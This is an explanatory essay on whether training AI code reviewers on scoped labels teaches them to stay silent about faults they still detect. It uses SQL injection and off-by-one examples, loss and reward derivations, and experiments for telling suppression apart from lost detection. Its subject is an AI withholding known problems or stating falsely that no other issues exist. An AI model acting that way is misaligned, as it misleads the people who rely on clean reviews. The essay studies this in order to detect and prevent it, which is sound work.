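# Does scoped supervision teach models to stay silent about problems outside the scope?

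## What scoped supervision is and where it occurs

Scoped supervision means training an AI model on labels or rewards that cover only some of the problems in the training examples. The problems covered are the scope, and a real problem outside it is an out-of-scope problem. Scoped supervision is used mostly to train models that check work, such as code reviewers and graders of mathematical solutions.

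Suppose an online shop has a short function that searches a customer's own items for the name the customer types into a search box, then copies the matches into a list with room for 60 entries. The function has two faults.

One is an SQL injection. Programs use the language SQL to send commands to databases, and this function pastes whatever the customer typed straight into the command. A customer who types a fragment of SQL instead of a name can change what the command does. In an example from MITRE's *CWE-89*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, a user types `name' OR 'a'='a`. Since 'a' always equals 'a', every item meets the search condition, and the database returns all users' items instead of only that user's.

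The other fault is an off-by-one error, a limit that is one too high or one too low. The 60 places in the list are numbered 0 to 59, but the loop that fills them continues to number 60 and writes past the end. A search with 61 matches is enough to cause this, even if nobody attacks the shop. MITRE's *CWE-193* shows nearly the same loop and lists crashes and corrupted memory among the consequences.

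In the training label for this function, a human reviewer points out that the query is open to SQL injection and explains how to fix it, but doesn't mention the fault in the loop. The label would be the same whether the reviewer missed that fault, had instructions to look only for security flaws, or stopped after finding one fault.

Suppose a developer trains a model on thousands of examples labelled like this. Someone then gives the model a new function with both faults, along with an open prompt, meaning a request to report every significant problem. Does the model report the off-by-one error less often than it did before the training, even though it can still detect it? Detecting a problem means being able to tell that it is there, and reporting it means stating it in the output. Suppression is a fall in reporting of a problem that the model can still detect. A model has not learned silence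 if it never noticed the error or left it out because of a scoped prompt, meaning a request that names one kind of problem or one narrow task.

### Critics and reward models

A critic is a model that writes out the problems it finds in a piece of work, and a code reviewer is one kind. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained early critics on summaries of short texts. People who saw the critiques found about 50% more flaws than people who worked alone. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, extended this to code with CriticGPT, a model meant to help the people who rate ChatGPT's answers. CriticGPT also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that raters had marked "flawless".

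Critics have since come into everyday use. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes an OpenAI code reviewer that by October 2025 handled more than 100,000 external pull requests (proposed changes to a shared body of code) a day. The best reviewers now find most of the bugs that people have confirmed in open-source projects. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) gave review agents 1,000 past changes, each with a known bug. An agent running Claude Opus 5 named the bug in its top five comments 71.9% of the time, up from 47.7% for Opus 4.6 five months earlier. As detection improves, there is less reason to assume that a reviewer failed to notice a problem it didn't mention.

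A reward model scores outputs, and developers use the scores to train another model or to pick the best of several answers. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the usual kind. A person marks which of two responses to the same prompt is better, and training then minimises

−log σ(r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r))

where r is the model's score, x the prompt, y_c the chosen response and y_r the rejected one, and σ turns the difference in scores into a probability. The loss shrinks as the chosen response pulls ahead. A variant, the process reward model, gives each step of a solution its own mark: correct, neutral or incorrect. Developers can also skip the special training and ask an ordinary language model to judge, sometimes against a rubric, which is a written list of criteria.

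Developers train critics in three main ways, and often combine them. In supervised fine-tuning, the critic learns to reproduce critiques written by people or a stronger model. Training lowers the sum of −log P(next token | everything before it) over the critique's tokens, which are words or parts of words. The model isn't trained to predict the prompt or the code under review, which serve only as input. It also learns where to stop. Lambert describes a small model that rambles before fine-tuning and, a few hundred steps later, gives short answers that end cleanly. For the shop function, the target is a remark about the injection followed by a marker that ends the text.

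Preference training uses comparisons between answers instead of example answers to imitate. McAleese and colleagues sampled several critiques of the same code, had contractors rate them, and trained a reward model on the ratings of overall quality. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the critic directly on pairs of better and worse critiques, without a separate reward model. *Steer, Don't Solve* (2026) trains small critics for coding agents by fine-tuning followed by DPO, with Claude Opus 4.6 as both teacher and judge.

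In reinforcement learning, the critic writes its own critiques, and a reward model or some other check scores each one. Training makes outputs that score above some baseline more probable and those that score below it less probable. *SCOPE* (2026), a code-critic project whose name is coincidental, says that fine-tuning teaches the model what kind of critique to write, and reinforcement learning teaches it which critiques help. Supervision can be scoped at either stage, if the critiques used for fine-tuning leave out some kinds of problem or the score doesn't account for them.

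All this work uses two measures. Precision is the share of reported problems that are real, and recall is the share of real problems that the model reports. A reviewer that makes ten comments, eight of them right, on code with sixteen real problems has a precision of 80% and a recall of 50%. Raising one tends to lower the other. Trębacz and colleagues accept false alarms from a reward model used in training, where catching errors matters most, but they gave up some recall in the reviewer they shipped, because developers stop using a tool that raises too many false alarms. A comment is worth posting only if its expected benefit exceeds the effort of checking it plus the expected harm from a false alarm. According to OpenAI's *Codex code review in GitHub*, the deployed reviewer posts only problems in the top two priority classes. Some silence is therefore deliberate and unrelated to what the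 labels left out.

Recall also depends on which problems the test set lists. If the test set has the same scope as the training labels, it leaves out the off-by-one error, and a model that has stopped reporting such errors loses no recall. McAleese and colleagues partly guarded against this. Contractors inserted a bug into each piece of code and wrote a critique describing it. They then rated other critiques on whether they caught that bug and, separately, on whether they missed any clear and severe issue.

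### How a scope arises

Sometimes the task names one kind of issue, as when a company wants a reviewer to look only for security flaws. Annotators who grade a solution step by step may stop at the first wrong step, so later errors get no label. A grader that sticks to a rubric's fixed list of criteria ignores any fault the list omits. Annotation guidelines can also cap the number of errors to mark. If the cap is five, for example, the annotator leaves a sixth error unmarked.

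In *SecureReviewer*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) built a security reviewer that closely resembles the shop example. They started with about 138,000 comments from a general code review dataset and kept 4,089 that dealt with security. GPT-4o rewrote each comment to give the type of security issue, a description, the impact and a suggested fix, in a fixed pattern. The training loss gives extra weight to the words that name the type. SQL injection falls under "input validation", and numeric errors, which include off-by-one errors in MITRE's classification, fall under "type and data handling". The scheme therefore covers both of the shop's faults, but each training example can name only one type.

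The same dataset has 585 examples labelled "Non-Issue", which are code changes that no reviewer commented on. If one of these changes contains a fault that everyone overlooked, the label explicitly marks the faulty code as clean, which is a stronger signal to the model than omitting the fault.

A security scope probably excludes most of what reviewers comment on. *SeRe* (2026), another dataset of security reviews, cites a finding that only 1% of review comments in Chromium, the project behind the Chrome browser, concerned security. This suggests how narrow the scope is, but it isn't a count of missed bugs, because many of the other comments were probably questions or matters of taste.

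General code review data also has a scope, although nobody chose it. Yang and colleagues point out that human review comments can be too narrow to serve as ground truth, and that benchmarks built on them can penalise a valid finding because the original reviewers missed it. The benchmark score is then misleading. If the same comparison were used as a training reward, it would discourage the model from making such findings.

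### Three rival answers

The model may learn that other problems do not count, which would be worrying. In every training example with a second fault, the approved critique leaves that fault out. A model that generalises broadly from this would show suppression in the full sense, omitting the off-by-one error in new settings even when a user asks for every problem.

The model could instead learn a rule confined to the task, something like "in this format, with this sort of request, write about injections", and drop it when the request changes. It would leave out the loop under a prompt that resembles the training prompts and mention it under an open one. Much would then depend on the wording of the training prompt. If the prompt asked for security flaws, a label that left out the loop was correct. The prompt "Review this code" doesn't justify the omission, so the model has to infer the scope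 from the labels alone.

One simple answer is that the model gets better at finding injections and otherwise doesn't change. A few thousand fine-tuning examples are a small addition to the enormous amount of code and code review the model has already read, and they may teach it nothing about loops. The model would then report off-by-one errors as often as it did before, under any prompt.

Each of these answers could be right for a different model or training method. They imply different responses to the open prompt, so experiments can tell them apart, as long as the experiments also measure whether the model still detects the fault.

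Models do not always report the problems they detect. Saunders and colleagues found that their models were better at judging whether an answer had a flaw than at writing a critique that identified it, and saw no clear sign of this gap closing in larger models. More recently, *RPCBench* (2026) tested seven reasoning models on requests for recommendations that rested on a faulty premise. In 6,625 of 31,172 responses, the model's reasoning identified the fault but the final answer left it out. Neither result shows that scoped labels cause this silence.

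### What people take a clean review to mean

The answer matters because people read a review with no complaints as evidence that nothing is wrong. The strength of that evidence depends on how often the reviewer reports a problem that is present. Suppose one function in five contains an off-by-one error, and a reviewer with no false alarms reports 70% of them. After a clean review, the chance that the function has such an error drops from 20% to about 7%. If scoped training has cut the reporting rate to 10%, a clean review lowers the chance only to about 18%, but the reader can't tell the difference because the two reviews look the same.

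Trębacz and colleagues call over-reliance a serious risk and warn that teams could start to treat a clean review as a guarantee of safety. Automation research calls the resulting mistakes errors of omission, where people miss problems that an automated aid did not flag. AI systems that read other tools' output have a related weakness. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) had language models audit C and C++ functions with notes from a code analyser, some of them fabricated. False notes that a missing safety check was present lowered the detection of real vulnerabilities by up to 19 percentage points, compared with true notes about the same operations. False notes that a check was missing never significantly lowered accuracy and often raised it, because the model looked for the check and found it. An explicit false assurance is stronger than silence, so the 19-point figure doesn't apply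 directly to a clean review.

Often there is no second reader to catch the omission. *On Autopilot?* (2026) studied open-source changes written with AI help by contributors who had not previously owned any of the code. Projects merged about 80% of these changes without explicit review, so if an automated reviewer runs on one, its comments may be the only ones the change receives.

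## Kinds of silence and how to tell them apart

Suppose the reviewer makes only one comment on the shop function, which correctly identifies the SQL injection but doesn't mention the loop that writes past the end of its list. Five situations could produce that review, and not all of them are suppression.

The model may stay silent because it cannot detect the error, which is different from suppressing a report of it. It would then miss the error under any prompt, and would do no better than chance at picking out the faulty loop when shown it beside a corrected one. Scoped training could conceivably cause this by making the model lose some of what it had learned about loops. The remedy would be to teach it detection again.

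The model may detect the error but not report it, even under an open prompt. If it reported the error before the training, this is the clearest case of suppression.

Another model might mention the loop only when a user asks for every significant problem. Whether this counts as suppression depends on the other prompt. A fall in reporting under "Review this code" is also suppression, though limited to certain prompts. If the user asked only about injections, the model may just be answering the question.

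The review might also end with the false statement "No other issues found." This counts as suppression only if the model detected the error and used to report it. Otherwise it is an overconfident mistake about the code.

Lastly, the user may have asked for the omission, for example by writing "List only SQL injections, because another tool checks the rest." A reviewer that complies is behaving correctly, even if it detects the error.

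### Comparing prompts, before and after training

A basic measure compares reviews of the same code under two prompts. For each problem i, let o_i be the share of open-prompt reviews that report it, and s_i the share of scoped-prompt reviews that do. The item-level gap is

g_i = o_i − s_i, counted only where o_i > 0

The condition limits the measure to problems that the model reports at least once under the open prompt. Without this condition, an error that the model cannot detect would count as a gap of zero and lower the average.

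In a hypothetical set of 100 functions, each function has one off-by-one error and gets one review per prompt. The open prompt elicits 80 of the errors, and the scoped prompt, which asks about injections, elicits 20 of those 80. The calculation excludes the 20 errors that the open prompt did not elicit, so the average gap is (80 − 20)/80, or 75 percentage points.

Chance alone can produce a gap, because reviews of the same code differ from run to run. For example, a model might report each error half the time under either prompt. The gap is calculated only from errors the model reported under the open prompt, and it would report half of those under the scoped prompt. The gap would then be 50 points, even though the scoped prompt had no effect. An experimenter can avoid this by choosing the errors with one set of open-prompt reviews and measuring the gap with a fresh set.

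A more serious limitation is that the gap can't show what training did. A model that follows narrow requests has a large gap before any scoped training, and training that silences a model under every prompt can make the gap smaller. Suppose that after training on injection-only labels, the model reports just 20 of the original 80 errors under the open prompt, and 15 of those 20 under the scoped prompt. The open-prompt reviews now omit 60 errors that they used to include, yet the gap has fallen from 75 points to 25.

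The experiment therefore needs to list the errors that the model reports under the open prompt before it is trained on the scoped labels, then check which of them it still reports after training. It also needs to test whether the trained model can detect the errors it no longer reports. One option is to show it two versions of each function, identical except that one has a correct loop, and ask which version has the error. Suppose it answers correctly for 54 of the 60, with some of those answers being lucky guesses. A model that could detect 48 of the errors and guessed on the other 12 would get about six of the guesses right, for a total of 54. So roughly 48 of the missing reports are suppression, and 12 are lost ability. Sometimes there is already written evidence of detection, as when a reviewer notes an error in its log but omits it from the review.

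Even this doesn't prove that the incomplete labels were responsible, because fine-tuning on short critiques about one subject might shorten a model's reviews whatever the training code contained. Researchers could test this by training a second copy of the model on the same critiques, but with every loop in the code corrected so that the labels left nothing out. If both copies stopped mentioning loop errors, the cause would be the style or subject of the critiques, not the unlabelled errors.

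### Judging that an answer is flawed and naming the flaw

Researchers have studied the difference between detecting a problem and stating it since at least 2022, when Saunders and colleagues compared how well a model could write, judge and critique answers. The main task was summarising one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting. They also used synthetic tasks with answers that a program could check, including adding six-digit numbers and 3-SAT (finding true or false values that satisfy a logical formula). They trained one model on all the jobs together, so any mistake it could recognise when judging should also have been available to it when critiquing.

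To put the three abilities on one scale, they had the model write two answers to each question and compared three ways of choosing between them. Picking at random gave the generation score. For discrimination, the model chose the answer it rated less likely to contain a flaw, based on the probability it gave to "Yes" rather than "No" when asked whether there was one. For critique, the model critiqued each answer, people judged whether the critiques were valid and how severe the flaws were, and the answer with the less damaging critique was chosen. On the synthetic tasks, a program made these judgments instead of people.

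If a critique contained everything the model could tell about an answer, choosing by critique should have worked as well as choosing by rating. Choosing by critique did worse on the summaries and on 3-SAT, but better on addition and on RACE, a set of reading-comprehension questions. Across five models of increasing capability, the shortfall on summaries stayed about the same. On most of the synthetic tasks the difference may have shrunk as models improved, but on RACE the trend was the opposite. Saunders and colleagues concluded that such gaps depend on the task, and expected them to be harder to close on difficult, realistic tasks.

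The shortfall on summaries is weaker evidence of withheld knowledge than it first appears. A model could rate an answer as flawed without having found a flaw. Saunders and colleagues suggest, for example, that it might recognise the writing style of a labeller whose summaries were often weak. The critique task also required a critique of every answer, even a perfect one, so the model could not stay silent. The shortfall therefore probably reflects trouble finding the flaw or putting it into words rather than a tendency to keep quiet.

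Their yes-or-no question was also about the answer as a whole. A model asked whether the shop function has any flaw could answer yes because of the injection alone. To test whether the model detects the out-of-scope problem, the question has to be about the loop specifically.

The newer RPCBench results come closer to showing models leaving a known problem unreported, because the models' written reasoning shows which fault they had found, so we don't have to infer it from a rating.

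### Sensitivity and threshold

A model asked directly "Does this loop write past the end of the list?" may answer "yes" because it found the error or because it says yes to most questions of that kind. Signal detection theory provides a way to distinguish these two cases.

Imagine that the model gives every loop a suspicion score and comments on those that score above a threshold. Scores vary, but faulty loops score higher on average than correct ones. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations. It describes how well the model can tell faulty loops from correct ones. The threshold describes how much suspicion it takes before the model comments. If both sets of scores follow bell curves of the same width, then

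d′ = z(H) − z(F)

threshold = −z(F)

where H is the share of faulty loops that the model flags, F is the share of correct loops that it flags by mistake, and z turns a share into a position on the standard bell curve. The threshold is measured from the average score of a correct loop.

Suppose a model reviews 100 functions with faulty loops and 100 with correct ones. It reports 84 of the faulty loops before training and 50 after. Two different changes in the model could explain the drop.

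| | Faulty loops flagged | Correct loops flagged | Sensitivity (d′) | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 84 | 16 | 2 | 1 |
| After, if the threshold rose | 50 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| After, if sensitivity fell | 50 | 16 | 1 | 1 |

Recall drops to 50% whether the model's threshold rose or its sensitivity fell, but false alarms distinguish the two cases. If the threshold rose, false alarms almost disappear and precision climbs from 84% to 96%, so a team that tracked only precision would think the model had improved. Showing the model the two versions of a function side by side also distinguishes the cases, because it only has to choose the more suspicious loop, which doesn't involve a threshold. The model with the higher threshold would choose correctly about 92% of the time, and the one with lower sensitivity about 76%.

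In these terms, suppression means that a critic's threshold for reporting a problem rises while its sensitivity to the problem falls little or not at all. A critic can have a separate threshold for each kind of problem, so scoped training might lower the threshold for injections and raise it for loop errors. A total count of comments would hide both changes.

Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) showed in *Words Speak Louder Than Code* how easily such thresholds move. They gave eight models, including GPT 5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, 435 vulnerable C and C++ functions and a harmless counterpart of each. They varied the text around the code but not the code itself. Some prompts attributed the code to a senior security engineer or a newly hired junior developer. Others stated that an automated analysis had marked it safe or vulnerable. The rest framed the task differently, for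 instance by stressing either the delays that false alarms cause or the damage from a missed vulnerability.

Framing had the largest effect, and the direction was the same for all eight models. A sentence about avoiding delays cut recall by an average of 25 points compared with a neutral prompt, while a warning about security breaches barely changed it. Asking a model to identify violations of secure coding guidelines raised recall by 16 points, while asking it to verify that the code followed them lowered recall by 3.5 points. The two requests are arguably different tasks, however.

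Across 48 combinations of model, cue and wording, Shahriar and colleagues found that for each point recall rose or fell, the false positive rate moved 0.994 points in the same direction, with a correlation of 0.965. If alarming text had helped the models recognise vulnerabilities, recall should have risen without a matching rise in false positives. Instead, the models flagged more vulnerable and safe functions alike under alarming text, and fewer of both under reassuring text. The text therefore changed how readily the models flagged functions.

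However, the models could hardly tell the vulnerable functions from the harmless ones. Half the functions in the set were vulnerable, so flagging at random would give a precision of 0.5, and the models' precision stayed between about 0.49 and 0.55. With a recall of 80%, for example, even a precision of 0.55 implies a false positive rate of about 65% and a sensitivity (d′) of only about 0.45. A drop in recall under reassuring text therefore doesn't establish that the models recognised the vulnerabilities they stopped flagging and withheld them, since many of the earlier hits may have been lucky guesses.

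When the prompt credited the code to the senior engineer, GPT 5.2 changed its verdict on nine vulnerable functions from safe to vulnerable. These count as nine more correct detections, but the model named the real vulnerability in only two of them and was partly right in two more. In one of the others, duplicate names in a file could crash the program, but the model reported a pointer problem that did not exist. An experiment on the shop reviewer should count a report only if it names the loop error, and should include functions whose loops are correct.

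The effect also depended on the kind of vulnerability. Changing the supposed author moved recall by about 17 points for vulnerabilities that take some reasoning to find, such as division by zero, and by about 9 points for those with a recognisable surface pattern. The fault in the shop's loop, writing past the end of a block of memory, is of the second kind. Shahriar and colleagues think code with the first kind lies closer to the model's decision boundary, so a small influence can change the verdict. But each model gave one verdict per function, so the study can't show whether a model would report one fault and leave out another.

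### When a request excuses silence

An omission is easy to classify as obedient when the user has said that another tool checks the rest. Most requests are less explicit. A user who writes "Check this function for SQL injection" has told the model what to look for, but hasn't told it to keep quiet about anything else it finds.

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out how Anthropic intends its Claude models to behave, discusses a similar request. Someone who asks for one bug fix usually cares about the whole program, so Claude is meant to mention other bugs it "notices", though it may leave them unfixed. The word "notices" limits this duty to problems the model has detected, without obliging it to search for more. The constitution balances this duty against the user's right to make decisions about their own work, and Claude is meant to interpret requests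 neither too literally nor too liberally.

In OpenAI's equivalent document, the *Model Spec* (2025), whether the model should mention a problem depends on where the output goes. In its example, someone asks the model to add type annotations to a function that finds the smallest number in a list. The function starts from zero, so it wrongly returns zero whenever all the numbers are positive. If a developer has asked for the modified code and nothing else, the model should leave the bug in place and not comment on it, because the output may go to a program that a comment could break. In an interactive chat, the model should add the annotations and tell the user about the bug. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list no change to this example in the December 2025 and August 2026 revisions of the document, although both revisions included unlisted minor edits.

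OpenAI also considers it lying by omission to deliberately withhold information that would materially change the user's understanding. An explicit instruction can permit this, but hints from the context cannot. So under either company's norms, a model that notices the loop error while checking for injections in a chat should normally mention it in a sentence. Both companies present these norms as aims and acknowledge that their models do not always meet them.

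A model can fall short of the norms without showing suppression, since it may have ignored side issues before the scoped training too. Even if it used to mention the loop when asked to "Check this function for SQL injection" and stopped after the training, it might only have learned to take requests more literally. The open prompt avoids this ambiguity because a model that takes it literally should still report the loop.

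Output formats create harder cases. If a developer's program accepts only a field called "injections", the model has nowhere to report the loop error and is following instructions by leaving it out. But if the program also has an "other_issues" field and the model returns an empty list there after detecting the error, it has falsely reported that the code has no other problems. The program's narrow purpose doesn't excuse this. Similarly, suppose a user asks for an injection check and then asks whether the function is ready to deploy. If the model has detected the loop error, a bare "yes" is a false assurance.

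Developers and users can also want different things. A company might instruct its reviewer to discuss only injections, and a user might ask whether anything else is wrong. OpenAI gives developers' instructions priority over users' requests, but the model doesn't have to imply that the code is clean. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks a recipe assistant for sports news, and it replies that its expertise is in cooking. A reviewer could likewise answer that it checks only for injections. This follows the developer's instruction and lets the user know that the reviewer's silence about the loop doesn't mean the loop is correct.

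Sometimes it is unclear whether a problem falls within the scope. The off-by-one error in the loop writes past the end of a list and can corrupt memory, which attackers exploit, so many security reviewers would report it if asked for "security flaws." But most programmers think of an off-by-one error as an ordinary bug, so the request might seem to exclude it. If a model given that prompt didn't mention the error, it would be unclear whether it was following the instruction. Two experimenters could score the same review differently unless they had decided beforehand which faults count as security flaws.

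## What training teaches about a problem that no label mentions

The fine-tuning target for the shop function ends right after the remark about the SQL injection. The end marker is a token like any other, so training raises the probability that the critic stops there. If it stops, it can't go on to report the loop error, so training affects reports of that error even though no label mentions it.

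The strength of this effect follows from the loss. At each position, the critic computes a raw score for every possible next token and converts the scores into probabilities. A training step on −log P(end) raises the end marker's raw score in proportion to 1 − P(end) and lowers every other token's score in proportion to that token's probability. Suppose that after the injection remark the critic gives the end marker a probability of 0.3, gives 0.6 to the word "Also", which would introduce a remark about the loop, and spreads 0.1 over all other tokens. The step then pushes the end marker's score up by 0.7 units and the score for "Also" down by 0.6. A critic that had overlooked the loop might already give the end marker 0.95, and its scores would hardly move. Training therefore pushes hardest against mentioning the loop in the critics that were most likely to mention it.

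From this example, the critic could learn to report only security flaws, to make one remark per review, or to ignore loops, and each rule would lower the loss on the example equally. Which rule it learns depends on the other training examples and on what it had learned before.

### Negative, excluded or absent

The arithmetic is simpler for a classifier that gives each kind of problem its own probability f. Labels for such classifiers often list only the problems that annotators found and leave the rest blank. The simplest way to train on them, and perhaps the most common according to *Multi-Label Learning from Single Positive Labels* (2021), is to assume that every blank is a negative. The loss for one example is then the sum of

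−log f for each labelled problem, and −log(1 − f) for each unlabelled one.

In the shop function, this loss treats the blank for the loop error as proof that the loop is correct. It therefore penalizes a classifier more for detecting the error than for missing it. Giving the error a probability of 0.9 adds 2.3 to the loss, while giving it 0.09 adds about 0.09.

A developer can instead exclude the loop error from the loss. The code still contains the error, but the classifier's answer about it has no effect on training. If all the labels are positive, the developer can't exclude every blank, because without any negatives the classifier could minimise the loss by answering yes to everything.

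The error may also be absent from the training data because every loop in the code is correct, in which case the blank is accurate. The classifier is trained to give correct loops a low probability of error, but no example penalises it for flagging a faulty one, so its response to a faulty loop depends on how it generalises.

Ordinary fine-tuning of a critic treats an out-of-scope problem as a negative by default, since the end marker comes right after the injection remark. A developer could exclude the problem instead by leaving the end marker out of the loss wherever the code might have other faults. The critic would still learn to write the injection remark, but it wouldn't be trained to stop there. If the loops are all correct, the critic is trained to stop there, but only on code where it had nothing to add about the loop. It might still carry the habit of making a single remark over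 to code with two faults.

### When labels mention a problem only some of the time

Real labels are often patchy. One reviewer may mention a loop error that the next leaves out. In *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, Elkan and Noto (2008) worked out what a classifier learns from such data. They wanted to find proteins that belonged in a specialised database, which listed known members of a class but no confirmed non-members.

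Assume that reviewers never report a loop error that isn't there. For a given piece of code, the chance that a label mentions the error is then

P(mentioned) = P(real) × P(mentioned, if real)

The last factor is the labelling rate, the fraction of real errors that reviewers mention. If reviewers choose at random which real errors to mention, this rate is the same constant c for all code. A classifier that fits the labels then learns the probability that reviewers mention an error, which is c times the probability that the code contains one.

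Suppose a function has a 0.9 chance of containing a real loop error, and reviewers mention one in ten real errors. The classifier learns that the probability of reviewers mentioning a loop error here is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. If it reports only problems with a probability above 0.5, it will never report a loop error, because even a certain one gets only 0.1.

The classifier can still detect the error. Multiplying every probability by the same constant doesn't change their order, so faulty loops still score above correct ones. Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.5c, which is 0.05 here, restores the reports that a classifier trained on complete labels would make. Elkan and Noto illustrated this with 500 positive and 1,000 negative points on a plane. They labelled a fifth of the positives, treated all other points as negatives, and corrected the result with an estimate of c. In regions with many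 points, the corrected classifier drew nearly the same boundary as one trained on full labels. Incomplete labels therefore cause suppression in the strict sense, because they raise the effective threshold and leave sensitivity unchanged.

A critic that samples its words has no fixed threshold. If it has learned to mention the loop error with probability 0.09, it would do so in about one review in eleven. If it always chose the most probable next token instead, it would leave the error out every time, much as the classifier does.

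Scoped labels break the assumption of random labelling because the labelling rate depends on the kind of problem. It may be close to 1 for injections and exactly 0 for loop errors. The learned probability of the loop error is then 0.9 × 0 = 0. Faulty and correct loops both get zero, so no threshold can separate them, and the guarantee about their order no longer applies. The abstract of *Learning from biased positive-unlabeled data via threshold calibration* describes biased labelling as particularly challenging, with existing methods needing either a labelling rate for each example or restrictive assumptions about how the labels arose. A model might still represent the difference between faulty and correct loops internally and reveal it when asked a different question, but the formula can't show whether it does.

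Suppose that half the training examples have scoped labels, which never mention loop errors, and half have exhaustive labels, which always do. If the prompts don't distinguish the two kinds, the critic can learn only the overall labelling rate, which is 0.5. If each prompt states the scope of its label, the critic can learn a separate rate for each kind.

| Training data | Labelling rate for loop errors | Learned probability for an error that is 0.9 likely |
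|---|---|---|
| Labels mention one loop error in ten | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| Half scoped, half exhaustive, prompts unmarked | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| Same mixture, prompt marked as scoped | 0 | 0 |
| Same mixture, prompt marked as exhaustive | 1 | 0.9 |

With unmarked prompts, the classifier's probability for the error falls just short of the 0.5 threshold, even though half the labels are exhaustive. The classifier would report the error only if exhaustive examples made up more than about 56% of the data.

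These figures apply to a model that has fitted its training data perfectly and receives a prompt like the ones it trained on. A critic fine-tuned on a few thousand examples starts with its own reviewing habits and may fall well short of these values. The derivation also doesn't cover an open prompt worded unlike anything in the training data.

### What a reward does with an unlisted finding

In reinforcement learning, no reference text determines where a review ends. The effect on out-of-scope problems depends on how the reward scores a finding missing from the reference list. Suppose the list for the shop function contains only the injection. The critic has reported the injection and could also mention the loop error, which has a 0.9 chance of being real.

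Some rewards penalise the extra finding. *Reinforcement learning to improve large language model-based automated code compliance systems* (2026) uses one for a different task, writing the skeleton of a program. The main reward is the Jaccard similarity between the components of the generated skeleton and those of a reference, which is the number of components they share divided by the number that appear in either. If a developer scored code reviews this way, a critic that named only the injection would score 1/1. A critic that also correctly named the loop error would score 1/2, because only one of its two findings would be on the list.

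Other rewards give an unlisted finding no credit and no direct penalty. In *Sphinx* (2026), a code-review project, the reward depends on how well a review covers a checklist, so a remark about the loop earns nothing if the checklist omits it. Because longer reviews tend to satisfy more items by luck, the reward also includes a penalty based on the review's length relative to the reference. An extra true finding makes the review longer and can therefore lower the reward.

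A developer could also check each finding and reward any that turns out to be real, whether or not a label mentions it. For the loop error, a test could run a search with 61 matches and check for a write past the end of the list. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), a survey, describes running the code as the most faithful source of reward for programs written from a description, where a compiler or tests are available, but notes that this feedback is often sparse. Tests also can't confirm many review comments, such as a complaint about a confusing variable name.

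The table compares these rules, assuming a penalty of 0.05 for the extra length and 1 for a finding that fails its check.

| Reward for findings missing from the list | Injection only | Injection and loop error | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty (Jaccard similarity) | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| No credit | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| No credit, with a length cost | 1 | 0.95 | −0.05 |
| Credit if verified | 1 | 1.8 on average | +0.8 |

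A length penalty of 0.05 can have the same effect as a loss of 0.5 under Jaccard similarity, because some common training methods sample several reviews of the same code, subtract the average reward, and divide by the standard deviation. Suppose two of four reviews mention the loop error and the four are otherwise equally good. The two that don't mention it get a reward of 1 under either scoring rule. The two that do get 0.95 with the length penalty, or 0.5 under Jaccard similarity. In both cases, the rewards become +1, +1, −1 and −1. In practice, the reviews would differ in other ways too, and those differences would weaken the effect of the small penalty more than that of the large one.

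With verified credit, adding a finding raises the expected reward whenever the finding is more likely to be real than not, whether or not the original list includes it. But reinforcement learning can only reward reviews that the critic writes. If earlier fine-tuning on scoped labels has left the critic almost never mentioning the loop, it will rarely earn credit for doing so. If the critic still mentions the loop in 9% of its reviews, training can reinforce those mentions.

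### Images and names with missing labels

Photographs usually contain more objects than annotators label, so researchers who train image classifiers have long dealt with false negatives in their labels. Their results mostly fit the derivation. Experiments in *Spatial Consistency Loss for Training Multi-Label Classifiers from Single-Label Annotations* (2022) used one positive label per image and counted everything else as negative, which could steer the network towards predicting a single object even when the image showed several. Networks trained on the same kind of labels in *Acknowledging the Unknown for Multi-label Learning with Single Positive Labels* (2022) gave low probabilities to objects that were present, especially unlabelled ones. SecureReviewer's training examples have a similar form, since each names only one type of security issue.

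*Bridging the Gap between Model Explanations in Partially Annotated Multi-label Classification* (2023) compared two networks of the same design, one trained on full labels and the other on partial labels with the blanks counted as negatives. For each category, a heat map showed how much each region of the image contributed to the score. With partial labels, the maps kept their overall structure, but their highest values dropped sharply for objects that were present. This lowered the score, which is the average of the map. The network still responded to the right regions, only more weakly, which is roughly how suppression should look inside a network. However, the network always had some positive examples to learn from, because other images had labels for the same categories, whereas a model has no positive examples of a loop error that no label ever mentions.

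Researchers have studied the same problem in named entity recognition, the task of finding names of people, places and organisations in text. Every unmarked word counts as "not a name" by default, so a name the annotator missed becomes a negative example. Mayhew, Chaturvedi and colleagues simulated this in *Named Entity Recognition with Partially Annotated Training Data* (2019) by choosing a name, such as "Bangor", and unmarking it everywhere in the training text. They thought unmarking individual mentions at random would make the missing names too easy to find, because an unrealistically wide range of names would still have marked examples. Scoped labels are more like the harder case of unmarking a name everywhere, since they consistently omit a whole kind of problem.

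Sometimes labels are missing because of the annotation scheme. Miculicich and Henderson (2019), in *Partially-supervised Mention Detection*, used a dataset that marks a phrase such as "the taxi driver" only if the text refers to the same person again. Their detector found 73.7% of the marked phrases, and 90.5% after they cut the weight of unmarked words in the loss to 1%. This doesn't prove that the missing labels caused the detector to miss phrases at first, because giving negative examples less weight would make almost any detector flag more.

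In *Empirical Analysis of Unlabeled Entity Problem in Named Entity Recognition*, Li, Liu and Shi (2020) separated the effect of having fewer correct examples from the effect of training on false negatives, which are names treated as negatives because their labels are missing. They deleted between 10% and 90% of the labels from two well-annotated datasets, then trained each model once with the unlabeled names counted as negatives and once with those names excluded from the loss. Both versions had the same remaining labels, so any difference between them came from the false negatives.

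The false negatives caused most of the drop in performance. When 70% of the labels were missing, excluding the deleted names made a difference of about 41% in the F1 score of a BERT-based tagger on one dataset and 57% on the other. (F1 combines precision and recall, and BERT is a pretrained language model.) Having fewer examples mattered mainly when most of the labels were missing, and pretraining reduced that effect.

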